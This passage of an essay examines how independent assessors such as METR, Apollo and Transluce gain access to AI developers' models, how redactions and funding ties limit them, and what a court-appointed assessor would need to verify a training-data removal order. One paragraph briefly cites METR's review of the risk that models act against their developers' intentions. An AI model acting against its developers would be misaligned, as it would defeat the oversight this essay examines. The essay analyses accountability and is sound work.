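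OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes its pilot with Transluce as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' written reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce can appeal decisions to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

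Apollo accepted an unusual rule that lets it publish what an OpenAI employee said in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A monitor checking a training restriction would need more freedom to report what engineers reveal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would examine models during training, testing and internal use. Within three weeks, the scope of that work was in dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo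 Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The public knows about the disagreement because Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss the limits of its work. But no judge can settle it, whereas one could settle the disagreement between Apple and Bromwich.

### Who pays the assessors

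Anthropic has said that money for assessors should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays one of its assessors, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out assessors that depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but its engineers might have more trouble working without Claude Code.

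Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also questionable. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a court could not treat it as an independent check.

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support assessors, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

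### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, so its record gives some idea of whether an assessor will criticise a developer whose goodwill it depends on. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and, in summarising it, had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report.

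In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report about models acting against their developer's intentions. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought this was mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

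The next disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. An assessor with only the public report could not have discovered that the two versions differed.

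On the same day, 5 November, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact anything that wasn't public, a broader right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only set categories. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

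Readers therefore have METR's conclusion and a rough idea of what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This matters because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Earlier in the year, METR had examined AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since evidence about the speed of research is close to a developer's most valuable secrets. Evidence about training data is too, so an order restricting training should let the assessor give the judge all the evidence, even if the public sees only part of it.

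*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

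METR's reviews are good evidence that these ties have not silenced it. They are weaker evidence of how it would behave as an enforcer, because none of its findings has forced Anthropic to give up a model. Its good record also doesn't solve the problem of revocable authority, since a developer that expected a damaging finding could end a voluntary arrangement before the assessor reached that finding.

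A legal duty would remove that option. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such state requirement. How useful the law is for enforcing a training restriction would depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own safety policies would have no reason to search for a particular dataset. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, false reports would also be a risk, as the Gujarat trial showed. And a court would need the detailed findings, not just an overall opinion.

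### A hypothetical order to remove a dataset

Suppose a hospital group proves that a developer unlawfully trained a frontier model, A, on 200,000 patient letters. By the time the case ends, the developer has built on A in several ways:

- It trained a cheaper model, B, on answers that A wrote.
- It trained A further to make C, which only its own staff can use.
- It is using C to grade the answers of D, its next flagship model, during reinforcement learning.

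The court orders the developer to delete the letters, withdraw A and every model derived from it, and train any replacements from scratch. It defines a derived model as one that starts from another model's weights or learns from that model's outputs, including grades. The order therefore covers B, C and D, although the developer never showed the letters to B or D.

No current arrangement would let an assessor check all of this. METR's first project at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but a similar project in this case would examine D's reinforcement learning and miss the letters, which the developer used in A's main training. An assessor on Transluce's terms might be allowed to test C but could not publish the results. METR's terms at Anthropic would come closest, because the team could ask engineers which models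 had graded which. But the team would normally lack the architecture, which it would need to repeat a training run.

The assessor would need the following in addition:

- **The letters and A's weights.** A neutral party would keep sealed copies of both.
- **A complete family tree.** The developer would list every model it had trained since A, including internal and abandoned ones, with the starting weights of each and the models that wrote or graded its training data.
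- **The training record of every replacement.** This would include the architecture, and the assessor would need enough computing power to repeat parts of the training.
- **Accounts of computing use.** These would cover rented chips as well as the developer's own.
- **The models that customers use.** The assessor would check that they match the training records.
- **Control over the inspection.** The assessor, not the developer, would decide what to examine, and only the court could end the appointment.
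- **Enough time.** The appointment would have to last until the replacements were finished and cover later models that might descend from A.

If the court let the developer make the model unlearn the letters instead of retraining it, the court would also have to set a standard for success and let the assessor run relearning tests. An assessor with all these powers would effectively be a monitor.

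### Objections about cost and security

The developer would probably object first to the expense. Suppose the computing for one replacement model costs $200 million. Repeating 5% of the training at the same prices would cost the assessor $10 million. Inexpensive checks on every part of the run, at the 1.3% that Choi and colleagues estimated, would add $2.6 million. The total of $12.6 million is about 6% of the cost of retraining and well below the $30 million to $50 million that Gallo and colleagues estimated for an average monitorship, but it excludes the cost of the assessor's staff.

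A more serious problem is that spending this money might not reveal a violation. If the developer secretly used the letters again in only five of the run's 1,000 segments, an assessor who repeats 50 randomly chosen segments has a 77% chance of missing all five. Searching the declared training data for the letters would cost much less, but it would catch a developer that had left them in by mistake and miss one that had removed them from the record and used them anyway.

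The developer could also argue that every outsider with access to its weights and architecture gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either incident, but it considered both near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

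These incidents are a good reason for the assessor to run its tests on the developer's premises and take away only the results. Assessors at both companies already work on the premises.

Leaks to competitors are harder to prevent, since METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A court could require the assessor to serve one developer at a time and wait before working for another. OpenAI's rules already include such waiting periods. But an assessor with one client depends on that client for its income. The court could reduce this dependence by collecting the fees in advance and paying the assessor directly.

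### What a clean report is worth

Even a thorough assessor will make mistakes, so a clean report lowers the probability that the developer broke the order but cannot rule it out. How much it lowers that probability depends on how often violators pass the assessment. Nobody has measured that rate for training restrictions, and all the figures below are illustrative.

Suppose that before the assessment there is a 20% chance that the developer broke the order, and that 95% of compliant developers pass. If v is the share of violators that pass, then

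Pr(violation, given a pass) = 0.2 × v ÷ (0.2 × v + 0.8 × 0.95)

It is easier to follow with 1,000 developers, of which 200 broke their orders and 800 complied:

| | If 70% of violators pass | If 10% of violators pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant developers that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Violators that pass | 140 | 20 |
| Chance that a developer that passed is a violator | 140 ÷ 900, about 16% | 20 ÷ 780, about 2.6% |
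| Chance that a developer that failed is a violator | 60 ÷ 100, or 60% | 180 ÷ 220, about 82% |

In the first case, a clean report lowers the chance of a violation only from 20% to 16%. The assessor who relied on repeating 50 random segments, and missed the letters 77% of the time, would do slightly worse. In the second case, only about one in 39 clean reports would be wrong, but a report of a violation would still be wrong nearly a fifth of the time.

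The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the developer had already broken a promise to delete the same data, the court might put the chance of a violation at 50%. A clean report would then lower that chance to about 42% if 70% of violators pass, and to 9.5% if 10% do.

Hiring a second assessor with the same limited access would not help much. Even if the two assessors' mistakes were unrelated, two clean reports would reduce the original 20% only to about 12%, still far above the 2.6% from a single good assessment. Their mistakes would probably coincide, however. If the developer trained an internal model on the letters and neither assessor was allowed to see the model, both would miss that training.

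Before relying on any assessor, a regulator could roughly measure the pass rates. It could ask a research group to train small models, secretly using a forbidden dataset for some of them, and give the assessor the models and their training records, some of them falsified. The share of offending models that passed would be an estimate of v. That estimate would probably be too low, because a developer that stood to lose a frontier model would try harder to hide a violation than researchers running an exercise.
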